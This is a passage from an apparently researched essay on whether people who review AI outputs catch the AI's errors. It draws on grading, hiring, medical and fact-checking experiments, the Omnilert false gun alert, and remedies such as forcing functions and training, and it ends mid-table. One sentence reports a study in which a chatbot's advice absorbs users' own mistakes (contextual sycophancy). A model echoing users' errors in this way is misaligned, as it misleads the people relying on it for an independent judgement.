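*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; latest version August 2026) develops a general method for dividing work in this way and tests it on fact-checking. About 1,500 people judged whether statements were true after seeing an AI's estimate of the probability. The economists measured how often people were right at each level of the AI's confidence and used the results to predict how well other arrangements would work. They then tried those arrangements with about 2,000 new participants.

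| Who decided | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

People did worse than the AI when it was confident, but better when it was unsure. When the AI's estimate was 50%, which is no better than chance, people were right 62% of the time. The best arrangement therefore had people judge the statements that the AI rated between 33% and 69% likely to be true. Showing them the AI's estimate for those statements made almost no difference.

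The fact-checkers also gave the AI too little influence, but unlike the radiologists, they did so because they were overconfident in their own information. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Correcting their overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points for correcting their distrust of the AI. Telling overconfident reviewers how accurate a tool is may therefore do little to improve their accuracy.

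People have less to add when the AI is better. The experiment used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that with the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol and web access, the best arrangement would give people 14% of the statements instead of 46%, and would beat the AI alone by less than half a percentage point.

The warehouse case shows a weakness in using a tool's confidence to decide which decisions to automate. The count on the day of the jam was very low, so the productivity software would probably give its warning a high confidence score. The firm would then automate a decision in which the supervisor knew something important. A tool's confidence is based on the data it has, so it may be high even when an important fact is missing, and may be highest in the cases where that fact matters most.

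### AI marks and human marks

Teachers mark inconsistently too. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (Olivos, Kamelski and Ascui-Gac, 2025) cites evidence of racial and gender bias in marking, and of a halo effect, in which a teacher's earlier impression of a student affects later marks. It also cites studies showing that markers graded differently before and after lunch, and became inconsistent when they marked many tests without a break. Hiding students' names would reduce some of these problems but would not prevent fatigue.

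Heinrich, Baily and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes*, compared AI with human marking in randomised trials across four university classes, with 271 students and 3,080 short answers. For each question, the instructor marked about ten randomly chosen answers and wrote feedback on them. GPT-4 then marked the rest, guided by those marked answers and the instructor's criteria.

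AI marks tracked students' performance on other questions about as well as human marks did, though results varied between classes. Students were just under one percentage point more likely to ask for a new mark when a human had marked the answer. They were also about two points more likely to call the feedback helpful if a human had marked at least part of the test. Among students with lower entrance test scores, that difference was six points.

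These results show that AI can imitate an instructor, but not that it marks correctly. An instructor who is too harsh on unusual arguments would pass that harshness on to the AI through the ten examples. Students may also have accepted marks they thought wrong, since a new mark could be lower. Heinrich and colleagues suggest that AI could avoid tiredness and favouritism, but they did not test this.

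They also argue that running the same prompt again on the same answer would reproduce the same mark, but in the sociology study the marks varied from one run to the next. Olivos and colleagues had two GPT models mark 70 handwritten exams 100 times each. The AI's average marks agreed more closely with the human marks when the models had a template answer to compare with. Olivos and colleagues recommend using AI as a "second grader", so that a person looks again when the two marks differ widely, without assuming that either marker is right.

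### How far the replies succeed

Defenders of human review reply that reviewers may know facts the system lacks. The radiology experiment supports this, since the clinical history improved the radiologists' estimates. But the hiring managers also had information from interviews and CVs that the test lacked, and those who most often departed from the test did worse. One likely difference is that an impression from an interview is harder for other people to check than a laboratory result or a jammed belt. If so, employers have more reason to trust an override based on a specific fact than one based on a feeling about the person, although none of these studies compared the two directly.

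Another reply is that average accuracy can hide errors against particular people. Suppose that 60 of the tool's 100 errors fall among 100 outputs about the night shift. The tool is 90% accurate overall but wrong about the night shift 60% of the time. A reviewer who overrode all 100 of those outputs would correct 60 and make 40 correct ones wrong, cutting the total errors to 80. This reply depends on evidence that a given tool's errors are concentrated in this way. In the grading trials, most differences were small even among students with lower test scores and those who were the first in their family to attend university. Reviewers can also be biased against particular people, so overrides should be checked for concentrated errors too.

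The last reply is that a right to be heard does not rest on accuracy alone. Experiments can't settle the argument from dignity. The evidence against frequent overrides does not count against hearings, because a reviewer can listen to a worker, check the claim and still uphold the warning. The hiring managers and radiologists acted on their own judgement, without hearing a case from any applicant or patient.

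Students in the grading trials could ask for a human to mark an answer again. They did so for only 1.4% of answers, or about 43 of the 3,080, so the right took up little of the instructors' time. The one request that made a real difference revealed that someone had copied the AI's output into the university's system incorrectly, a mistake that no test of the AI's accuracy would have found.

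## Whether supervisors and teachers correct a wrong AI output

The four views differ in their values, but also on questions of fact: whether reviewers correct wrong outputs, whether better tools or training would help them, whether appeals change wrong decisions, and whether people can object without suffering for it. A right to human review protects nobody if reviewers let errors through, and Green assumes that they do when he argues against relying on review. Researchers who warn against overriding accurate tools would worry less if reviewers could tell when a tool was wrong.

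Employers and schools seldom know which AI outputs were wrong, so the clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers plant an error and observe how reviewers respond.

### Greek teachers who checked a wrong mark

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested 1,339 schoolteachers across Greece on marks with planted errors. Each teacher read one student's answers to an exercise in the subject they taught, saw a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, and entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

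The suggested mark was always wrong by three points. A list beside the exercise told the teacher which of the five answers were correct. About half the teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved 8, so the suggestion was too harsh. The others saw work with one correct answer, which deserved 2, so it was too lenient. The researchers also told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI system.

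They then measured the gap between each teacher's mark and the fair one. The gap was 3 for a teacher who accepted the suggestion and 0 for one who fully corrected it.

| Suggested mark | Fair mark | Average gap if "a colleague" gave it | Average gap if "an AI" gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

When the mark was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger if the mark was labelled as coming from AI. That figure is based on a difference of 0.3 points after adjusting for teachers' subject, county, age, education and other characteristics. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.2 points, or about 14%. By either measure, teachers were somewhat more willing to let an unfairly low mark stand when they thought a machine had given it.

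For lenient marks, the label made no statistically significant difference, but the estimate was imprecise, and the data are compatible with an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. When Goulas and colleagues analysed all the teachers together, they found that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks. The difference is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

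Seeing a wrong mark affected teachers more than being told that an AI had given it. When teachers thought a colleague had given the harsh mark, their own marks were still 1.4 points from the fair one on average, nearly half of the original error. The AI label added only 0.2 or 0.3 points. Teachers corrected even less of the error when the mark was too lenient, and a student with an undeserved 5 is unlikely to complain. A school that replaced its AI marker with a person, but still showed that person's mark to the teacher who checks it, would solve only the smaller part of the problem.

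No group of teachers marked the work without seeing a suggestion, which weakens this reading. Some teachers may have had their own reasons for not giving exactly 8, such as considering the one wrong answer a serious mistake. But the researchers report that teachers anchored strongly on the mark they saw, and it is hard to explain so large a gap otherwise when the correct answers were on the screen.

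The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. It was between 0.4 and 0.6 points in each of these groups, and close to zero among older teachers, those with only a first degree, science teachers and those less confident with technology. The uncertainty ranges overlap for some of these comparisons, including the one by age, so a school shouldn't choose its reviewers by age. It also shouldn't assume that the staff keenest on AI will be best at checking it.

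### Why the teachers deferred

Goulas and colleagues think teachers accepted harsh AI marks because they saw a strict machine as competent and accountable. After marking, each teacher rated the source of the suggested mark on five qualities, including ability, fairness and responsibility. In their analysis, perceived ability accounted for 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks, and perceived responsibility for 47%. These add up to 120%, so they can't be separate shares of the effect.

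The explanation also fits poorly with the ratings. Teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague even when the mark was harsh, although the difference was smaller than for lenient marks. If the AI label lowered teachers' opinion of the marker's ability, a higher opinion can hardly explain why they deferred. The order of the questions raises another doubt, because teachers who had left a low mark in place might then have rated its source highly to justify their decision. Goulas and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. The experiment gives good evidence that the label affected how teachers responded to harsh marks, but much weaker evidence of why.

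The task was also unusually easy to check, because teachers had a list of which parts were right, which they wouldn't have when marking real essays. Goulas and colleagues argue that experts who miss visible errors are even less likely to catch subtle ones, which seems reasonable. But the teachers had little at stake, since the student was fictional and the reward for finishing the survey was a €0.50 donation to charity. Some may have skimmed a page that they would have read properly if a real student's grade depended on it. In a real school, though, fatigue and time pressure would probably cause teachers to miss more errors.

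### Biased recommendations in hiring

A teacher can spot a wrong mark by looking at a single piece of work, but some errors show up only across many decisions. A hiring tool that prefers white applicants may recommend only qualified people, so each recommendation looks fine on its own.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people filter out this kind of error. The researchers recruited 575 people online in the United States, 528 of whom gave usable data, and asked them to choose candidates for jobs ranging from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable. Anyone who avoided the unsuitable candidate therefore had to pick more people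 from one group than the other.

Participants did the first round without help. In the later rounds they saw recommendations from a simulated AI, which was neutral, moderately biased or completely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on the behaviour of real language models. These are the results for well-paid jobs, averaged over the three comparison groups:

| AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
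|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Completely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Completely biased against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants showed no clear preference when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI was moderately biased, they reproduced its bias almost exactly. Their choices differed significantly from the AI's only when the AI was completely biased, and they still followed it about nine times in ten. In some conditions, even participants who called the recommendations poor shifted towards them.

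These results are a problem for any employer that relies on recruiters to remove a tool's bias, but they don't show that the participants were careless. The four suitable candidates were equally good, so a participant who could not choose between them lost nothing by using the recommendation to break the tie. Each participant also saw each kind of recommendation only once, far too few times to notice a pattern. Wilson and colleagues therefore tested whether review removes a bias that the reviewer can't see, and it did not. Someone with records of several hundred decisions, such as an auditor or a union, could find the bias much more easily.

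The participants were not professional recruiters, and many had only a little experience hiring or managing staff. But those with more experience did not appear to resist the AI's bias any better.

Results from a working recruitment platform are more favourable to people. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) compared lists of candidates from recruiters who searched a CV database by hand, from AI matching, and from a combination of the two. The recruiters' lists were fairer on gender than those from AI alone, and more deliberation by people led to fairer lists. Recruiters who search for themselves form a view of the candidates before any software ranks them, whereas Wilson's participants saw the recommendations beside the CVs. That might explain the difference, though the two studies also looked at different kinds of bias. A fairer list also doesn't show that the recruiters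 corrected particular mistakes. Kaya works for Jobindex, a Danish recruitment company.

### Pathologists and physicians

Medical studies offer a useful comparison because the reviewers are highly trained and researchers can often establish the right answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimates in front of them. These estimates came from a real AI system and were badly off for about half of the images.

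Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level that one kind of DNA test requires. In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, an expert switched to the AI's side of that line. The expert corrected a mistake in 29 of these and changed a correct answer to a wrong one in the other 38. The researchers divided 38 by 560 and reported an automation bias rate of 7%.

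That number is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. Among cases where a correct expert saw a wrong AI estimate, the rate must have been higher. But some of the 38 reversals might have happened without AI, because people who judge the same image twice often give two different answers. No group repeated the task without AI to measure this.

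The experts' estimates still moved closer to the true percentage on average. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points with unlimited time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with ten seconds. Practice may explain part of the improvement, since everyone did the unaided round first. The harmful reversals were no more frequent under time pressure, but the estimates they produced were further from the truth.

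In the researchers' statistical model of an expert's final estimate, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. An expert who first said 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would therefore tend to end near 30%, on the other side of the line. This helps to reconcile two seemingly conflicting findings, because someone who moves part of the way towards every output will seem too trusting when it is wrong and too sceptical when it is right. The radiologists who underused an AI's predictions seemed too sceptical in this way. A good reviewer moves less when the output is bad. The pathologists did this to some extent, but poor estimates still influenced them. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

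Reviewers might learn from experience when to distrust a tool. A supervisor who sees the same packers every week has many chances to notice when the software is wrong about one of them. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* with 105 physicians, who treated 60 fictitious patients one after another. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

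The classification was meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. But the physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, on which the correct answer was 50 for both groups. Their average rating was about right for the other patients, at 51, but far too high for the "highly sensitive" patients, at 70.

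In a second experiment, with 118 other physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0. The physicians gave average ratings of 68 and 47.

It is doubtful how much of this is specific to AI, because people often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, and no group of physicians saw the same labels from a human source. Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier version with members of the public, which did not describe the classification as an AI's. As with the Greek teachers, seeing a wrong label may matter more than its source. Nobody told the physicians that the AI was untested, and they had no other facts about the patients.

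The result casts doubt on whether reviewers will learn a tool's faults just by using it. The physicians saw the outcome of every decision immediately, which few supervisors do. Labels can also limit what reviewers learn. The physicians withheld the drug from many "less sensitive" patients, so they had fewer chances to see it work for those patients. Similarly, a supervisor who stops giving demanding work to packers the software labels slow will rarely see them do it well.

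### What override rates can and cannot show

Outside experiments, the usual evidence that people defer to software is that they rarely override it. In Poland, for example, employment offices used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers, and the software assigned a profile. Clerks could change the profile but did so in fewer than one case in 100. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, criticised the scheme, and in 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the government had set up part of it without a proper basis in statute. The government abandoned the scheme the following year.

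Critics took the low override rate as proof that clerks followed the computer. They may well have been right, since clerks reportedly lacked time, feared trouble with their superiors and thought the software objective. But the rate doesn't distinguish clerks who deferred to the software from those who disagreed but kept quiet or those who agreed with the profile. Clerks could also have avoided an unwanted profile by recording an answer differently, which would not have counted as an override.

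The rate also means little unless we know how often the software was wrong. Suppose two warehouses each issue 1,000 draft warnings, and supervisors at each reject ten.

| | Wrong warnings | Rejected | Rejected warnings that were wrong | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Warehouse B | 100 | 10 | 1 | 108 |

Supervisors at firms A and B both overrode 1% of warnings. Those at A caught every mistake, while those at B did no better than if they had picked ten warnings at random. To tell these cases apart, a firm would need to investigate a sample of the warnings that supervisors approved, as well as those they rejected.

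High override rates are just as ambiguous. The hiring managers who most often overruled their test made worse hires. Public schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use a system called Omnilert to search camera footage for guns. It has sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% of them warranted a police response, according to a state inspector general's report described by The Baltimore Banner. Staff must have dismissed nearly every alert. But a reviewer who dismissed them all without looking would also have been right more than 99% of the time, and would have missed any real gun.

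### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

One of Baltimore County's false alerts led to an armed search even though reviewers had cancelled the alert. On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice and had a bag of Doritos. Police arrived, pointed guns at the students, handcuffed them and found no weapon.

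Several people handled the alert before the police came. Omnilert's own staff review any alert above a set threshold before the school receives it, as Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, explained. In this case they thought that the image looked like a gun and passed it on, the company told The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. The rest of the sequence comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025):

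- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert issued the alert.
- 7:05 to 7:06 p.m.: two school safety officials and a police representative reviewed it and cancelled it.
- 7:17 p.m.: the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct.
- 7:23 p.m.: the first officer arrived.

CBS News Baltimore's *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* reports that officials cancelled the alert after the search. The district's account, in which the cancellation came first, is more credible. The students' lawsuit against the district and Omnilert, filed on 17 November 2026, also says that officials cancelled the alert within two minutes, and Omnilert agrees.

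The district said the principal did not know the alert had been cancelled. The inspector general found that she had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the image on her phone, which could have led her to overlook the later message cancelling it. She said she noticed the cancellation only after the police told her the grounds were clear. The students' lawyer, however, told WMAR-2 News that she overrode the cancellation (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*). According to the complaint, as summarised by International Business Times UK (*AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*), she sent the school's officer a screenshot of Allen more than ten minutes after the cancellation. The complaint also says the responding officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns. No court has ruled on these claims.

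Whichever account is right, the reviewers responsible for checking the alert did so correctly and quickly. Their decision failed because other people still had the original alert. Fifteen people received it, five from the school system and ten from the police. The district says that it sends alerts to other administrators only "for awareness purposes", but an image of a student who might have a gun is likely to prompt anyone who sees it to act. The principal may have thought that she was being careful. At least four people or groups handled the false alert after the software produced it, and the only group that judged it correctly could not get the others to follow its decision.

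According to the complaint, the alert had a confidence rating of 90%. If the thousands of alerts that turned out to be harmless typically had similar ratings, the ratings were badly calibrated, and anyone who took them literally would have been alarmed needlessly.

Omnilert apologised to the students and told WMAR-2 News that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The arrangement didn't ensure this, because the cancellation was another message that a recipient could miss. Similarly, a supervisor might reject a draft warning to a worker because the belt had jammed, but if the personnel office has already received a copy, the warning could still count towards the worker's dismissal.

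## Whether interfaces, training and procedures help reviewers disagree

Officials in Baltimore County recognised a false alert within two minutes, but reviewers in most of the experiments accepted many wrong outputs. Researchers have tried to help reviewers by changing what they see on the screen, training them, or changing the rules they work under.

A good remedy should widen the gap between how often reviewers reject the software's wrong warnings and how often they reject its correct ones. Suppose a supervisor rejects 40% of the wrong warnings and 10% of the correct ones, a gap of 30 percentage points. After a training course, the supervisor rejects 60% of the wrong warnings and 30% of the correct ones. The supervisor now disagrees much more often, but the gap is still 30 points, so by this measure the course has not improved the supervisor's judgement.

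### Deciding before seeing the output

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". Reviewers who work with AI may have to record their own judgement before seeing its output, wait for the output, or ask to see it. According to *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), recording a judgement first should counter anchoring, in which an initial recommendation influences people before they have formed a view.

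In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement, but in a quarter of the questions it chose the wrong ingredient to replace. Some participants saw its suggestions with an explanation, some had a forcing design, meant to make them think before accepting a suggestion, and others had no AI.

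| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing clearly helped when the AI was wrong, but it undid less than half of the harm. Overall accuracy was about the same with forcing as with explanations, so forcing probably lowered accuracy when the AI was right. A rough calculation gives 67% with forcing and 72% with explanations for those questions. The forcing designs' results did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that recording a judgement first works better than waiting.

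Participants also found the forcing designs more complex to use. The benefit was less certain for people who don't enjoy demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, they got better at spotting the right ingredient but did not clearly improve at choosing its best replacement.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Reviewers who record their own judgement first may still move towards the AI's, as the pathologists did. But the record of their first judgement is useful. If a supervisor has to write "belt stopped for three hours" before the draft warning appears, an auditor can later ask why the supervisor approved the warning.

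### Explanations, confidence figures and error records

An explanation should help a reviewer spot faulty reasoning, but it can also make a wrong output more persuasive. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance (accepting wrong outputs) only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. For example, a supervisor can quickly check an explanation that lists three hours with no items packed, but has to investigate from the beginning if the explanation is "low overall productivity".

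Clickable sources give reviewers something to check a suggestion against. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which these sources helped people accept correct suggestions and reject incorrect ones, whereas explanations raised trust in both.

More detail about an AI's suggestion doesn't always help people with relevant experience. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and crowdworkers judged tutoring decisions with or without AI suggestions. On questions the AI got wrong, tutors who saw only its verdict were wrong 66% of the time, and crowdworkers about 76%. Some participants also saw highlighted text, written reasoning or both, but every group with AI suggestions made more errors on these questions than the group without them.

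Explanations may be more useful for revealing a bias that no single decision would show. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders with access to an AI's predictions of who would default. They were more likely to override the AI when an explanation revealed that it penalised women or non-white borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they looked at the predictions and avoided the explanations. A recruiter with hiring targets might also avoid explanations if they are optional.

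Confidence figures are meant to draw reviewers' attention to doubtful outputs. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found in 2020 that showing a model's confidence in each prediction helped people judge when to trust it, but did not make their decisions more accurate. The radiologists also saw probabilities, and used them worst when the AI's predictions were uncertain.

Encountering a tool's mistakes may not make reviewers better at checking its later output. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 crowdworkers check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The first three figures were all wrong for some participants and all correct for the others, which made no meaningful difference to how well they checked the next seven. Nobody told participants which figures had been wrong, so a clear record of past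 errors might still help.

### Training reviewers in AI literacy

Short training is easy to provide, but it may only teach people to distrust AI in general. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a text, about four minutes long, that explained to Estonian high school students how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. A control group read only a general introduction. The 36 students then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong.

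Students who had read the full text accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 37% of the correct answers, compared with 19%. Their rejection rate was therefore 14 points higher for wrong answers than for correct ones, compared with 25 points higher in the control group. The text did not clearly reduce over-reliance, though the sample was too small to rule out a useful reduction.

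Students who rejected a wrong answer also often failed to find the right one. Across both groups, students rejected wrong answers 69 times and went on to solve the puzzle correctly in only 22 of those cases. Similarly, a teacher who rightly distrusts an AI's mark can still replace it with another wrong mark.

Puppart and Aru cite earlier experiments with better results. Chiang and Yin reduced over-reliance with a short text warning people that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data, and Morrill and Noetel's five-minute text helped people avoid both kinds of mistake. However, in experiments by Peters and Scharlau, described by the German research centre TRR 318, urging people to be sceptical of an AI's advice did not improve their performance and tended to harm it. Reviewers may benefit more from knowing where a tool fails than from general scepticism, although these studies did not compare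 the two directly.

Longer, practical training looks more promising. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils practised checking a chatbot's answers and asking again when an answer fell short. Two days later, they and a control group solved science problems with a chatbot. The researchers offered both groups ready-made questions to ask it, half of which left out important information.

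Pupils who had taken the workshop rejected 49% of the poor questions and 26% of the good ones, compared with 33% and 21% in the control group. The gap between the two rates was wider for the workshop group, at 23 points compared with 12, but that difference could be due to chance. There was clearer evidence that they had become better at judging the chatbot's answers. They also asked a follow-up 59% of the time when they had used a poor question, compared with 28% in the control group.

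The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. The final sample of 116 also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. This study does not show that the benefit would last a term or carry over to teachers who review grades.

Training has other limits when reviewers use a chatbot to check their own judgement. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) found that users' mistakes spread into the AI's replies and made its advice worse. Training in AI literacy and prompting improved the advice but did not stop the mistakes from spreading. A reviewer who wants an independent opinion from a chatbot should therefore not tell it their initial judgement. Another study, reported in Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*,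 found that users with higher AI literacy overestimated their own performance more.

Paying people to be accurate does not replace better checking. In an experiment described in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, payment raised accuracy from 9% to 16% among people using an AI that was usually wrong, still below the 27% scored by people without AI. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a chance at a bonus and found no meaningful effect, though the bonus was only £0.75 and went only to the most accurate 10%.

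### Procedures for reviewing outputs

**Written reasons.** Many workplaces let a supervisor approve an output with a click but require a form to reject it. Beck and colleagues tested a mild version of this. Half of their participants only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while the others also had to correct it. The extra work led people to reject fewer figures, both right and wrong. Accuracy was 68% with the extra work and 66% without it, but this difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

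Making rejection easier would therefore produce more overrides, but perhaps not better ones. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the outputs and a second group correct the ones the first rejects, but they have not tested this. They also want researchers to study whether loan officers reject fewer AI recommendations when rejection requires paperwork.

An employer could instead require a reason for every decision, so that agreeing takes as much work as disagreeing. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick supported this indirectly in 2000, when they found that people doing simulated flight tasks made fewer automation errors if they were accountable for their overall performance or accuracy. But supervisors may soon start pasting in the same sentence. Writing reasons for 10,000 warnings a year would also take about 333 hours, at two minutes each.

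A second reviewer who has seen neither the algorithm's output nor the first reviewer's decision can't anchor on them. Suppose each reviewer rejects 60% of wrong warnings and 10% of correct ones. If their mistakes were independent, at least one would reject 84% of the wrong warnings and 19% of the correct ones, widening the gap between the two rates from 50 points to 65. The gain would be smaller in practice because both reviewers would read the same file and might overlook the same missing fact. An employer or school would also have to pay for two reviews of each case, so it might reserve the second for dismissals and accusations of cheating.

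A trial by No More Marking, a company that has teachers compare pairs of scripts instead of marking them one by one, shows how separate judgements can expose errors. The AI and human judges mostly agreed, but many of their biggest disagreements arose because teachers were biased against bad handwriting. The company ran the trial itself and did not test a second person's review of an AI output, but the results suggest that both judgements should be examined more closely when they differ.

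**Time and caseload limits.** A supervisor who has an hour to review 60 draft warnings doesn't have time to phone anyone about a conveyor belt. In Puppart and Aru's study, students who took longer over wrong answers accepted fewer of them, but students who took longer over correct answers rejected more. Beck and colleagues found a similar pattern, though slower participants were also more accurate overall. Neither study set time limits, so slower people may simply have been more careful or less sure of themselves. The pathologists didn't make harmful reversals more often under time pressure. Reviewers need enough time to obtain missing facts, but these results don't show that extra time alone improves their judgement.

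**Planted errors.** An employer can mix known mistakes into the algorithm's outputs and count how many its reviewers catch. Airports do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of bags. Planted errors also make errors less rare, which may keep reviewers alert. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching images missed 30% of targets when only 1% of the images contained one, but 7% when half did.

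The share of errors that reviewers catch can depend heavily on the kind of error planted. Participants in *Bias in the Loop* caught 82% of the figures with altered digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong part of a table, but just 31% of the errors they could spot only if they understood the rules for reporting emissions. A firm that planted only typing mistakes would therefore overrate its reviewers. Any firm running such a test would also need to count how many correct outputs its reviewers rejected, and to plant enough errors to estimate their catch rate reliably. If reviewers caught 12 out of 20, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The firm would also have to remove every planted warning, including copies sent to other staff, before it reached a worker's file.

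### Classrooms where teachers kept control of grades

Classroom trials show how review works when students receive the result, but they rarely measure how many wrong outputs teachers catch. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in an economics course with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. The software marked relevant sentences in an essay, judged whether the essay met each requirement and drafted comments. It left the boxes for the final feedback and score empty, so that a teaching assistant had to review and confirm each comment.

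Students whose feedback came from assistants using AI wrote better revisions than students whose assistants worked without it. The improvement was equivalent to moving from the 50th to the 70th percentile, though scores on a later test did not differ significantly. The gain was larger when assistants adopted more of the AI's suggestions, so useful review can involve agreeing with the AI often.

According to the University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them*, the assistants accepted 88% of the AI's judgements and changed the other 12%. The changes show that the assistants used their authority to overrule the AI, but not how many of its mistakes they missed. The trial had no comparison group whose boxes the AI had already filled in, so it can't show whether leaving them empty helped. The university had selected the assistants competitively and trained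 them, and most schools would find it hard to match the detailed marking criteria the assistants used.

A seven-week pilot in Washington State, described in *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025), gave teachers a similar degree of control. The researchers recruited 25 paid volunteers, four of whom withdrew for lack of time, and asked the others to spend 5 to 10 hours a week on the project. Nineteen tried the grading tool, and 13 of them completed a survey about it. Some of the researchers worked for the company behind the platform.

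*Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported that the AI graded a median of 92% of submitted work. Teachers treated these grades as provisional and often ignored or adjusted them. One teacher complained that the AI had scored some students out of 20 on a 10-point assignment, and others complained that it deducted points for things outside their marking criteria. Teachers valued the AI's written comments more than its grades, though 18% called the comments incorrect or misleading.

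These teachers volunteered and had weekly support from the researchers, so other teachers might check less carefully. A score out of the wrong total is also easy to notice. The pilot did not measure how often teachers caught plausible but wrong scores, the kind of error the Greek experiment tested.

Two registered trials may provide better evidence. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) was designed to have about 1,500 teachers grade work with no AI, with a suggested grade, or with the same grade and a short explanation. Some of the suggested grades would be wrong, so the trial could show whether explanations help teachers reject the wrong ones specifically. *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) was designed to give 3,000 teachers no AI, an ordinary chatbot, or an assistant trained to be either fair or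 harsh. The trials were due to end in January and July 2026, but neither had published results by December.

### Which remedies have the best evidence

The remedies in each group below are ordered by strength of evidence. The first group contains those that appeared to help people reject wrong outputs without an equal rise in rejections of correct ones.

| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| **More disagreement with wrong outputs** | |
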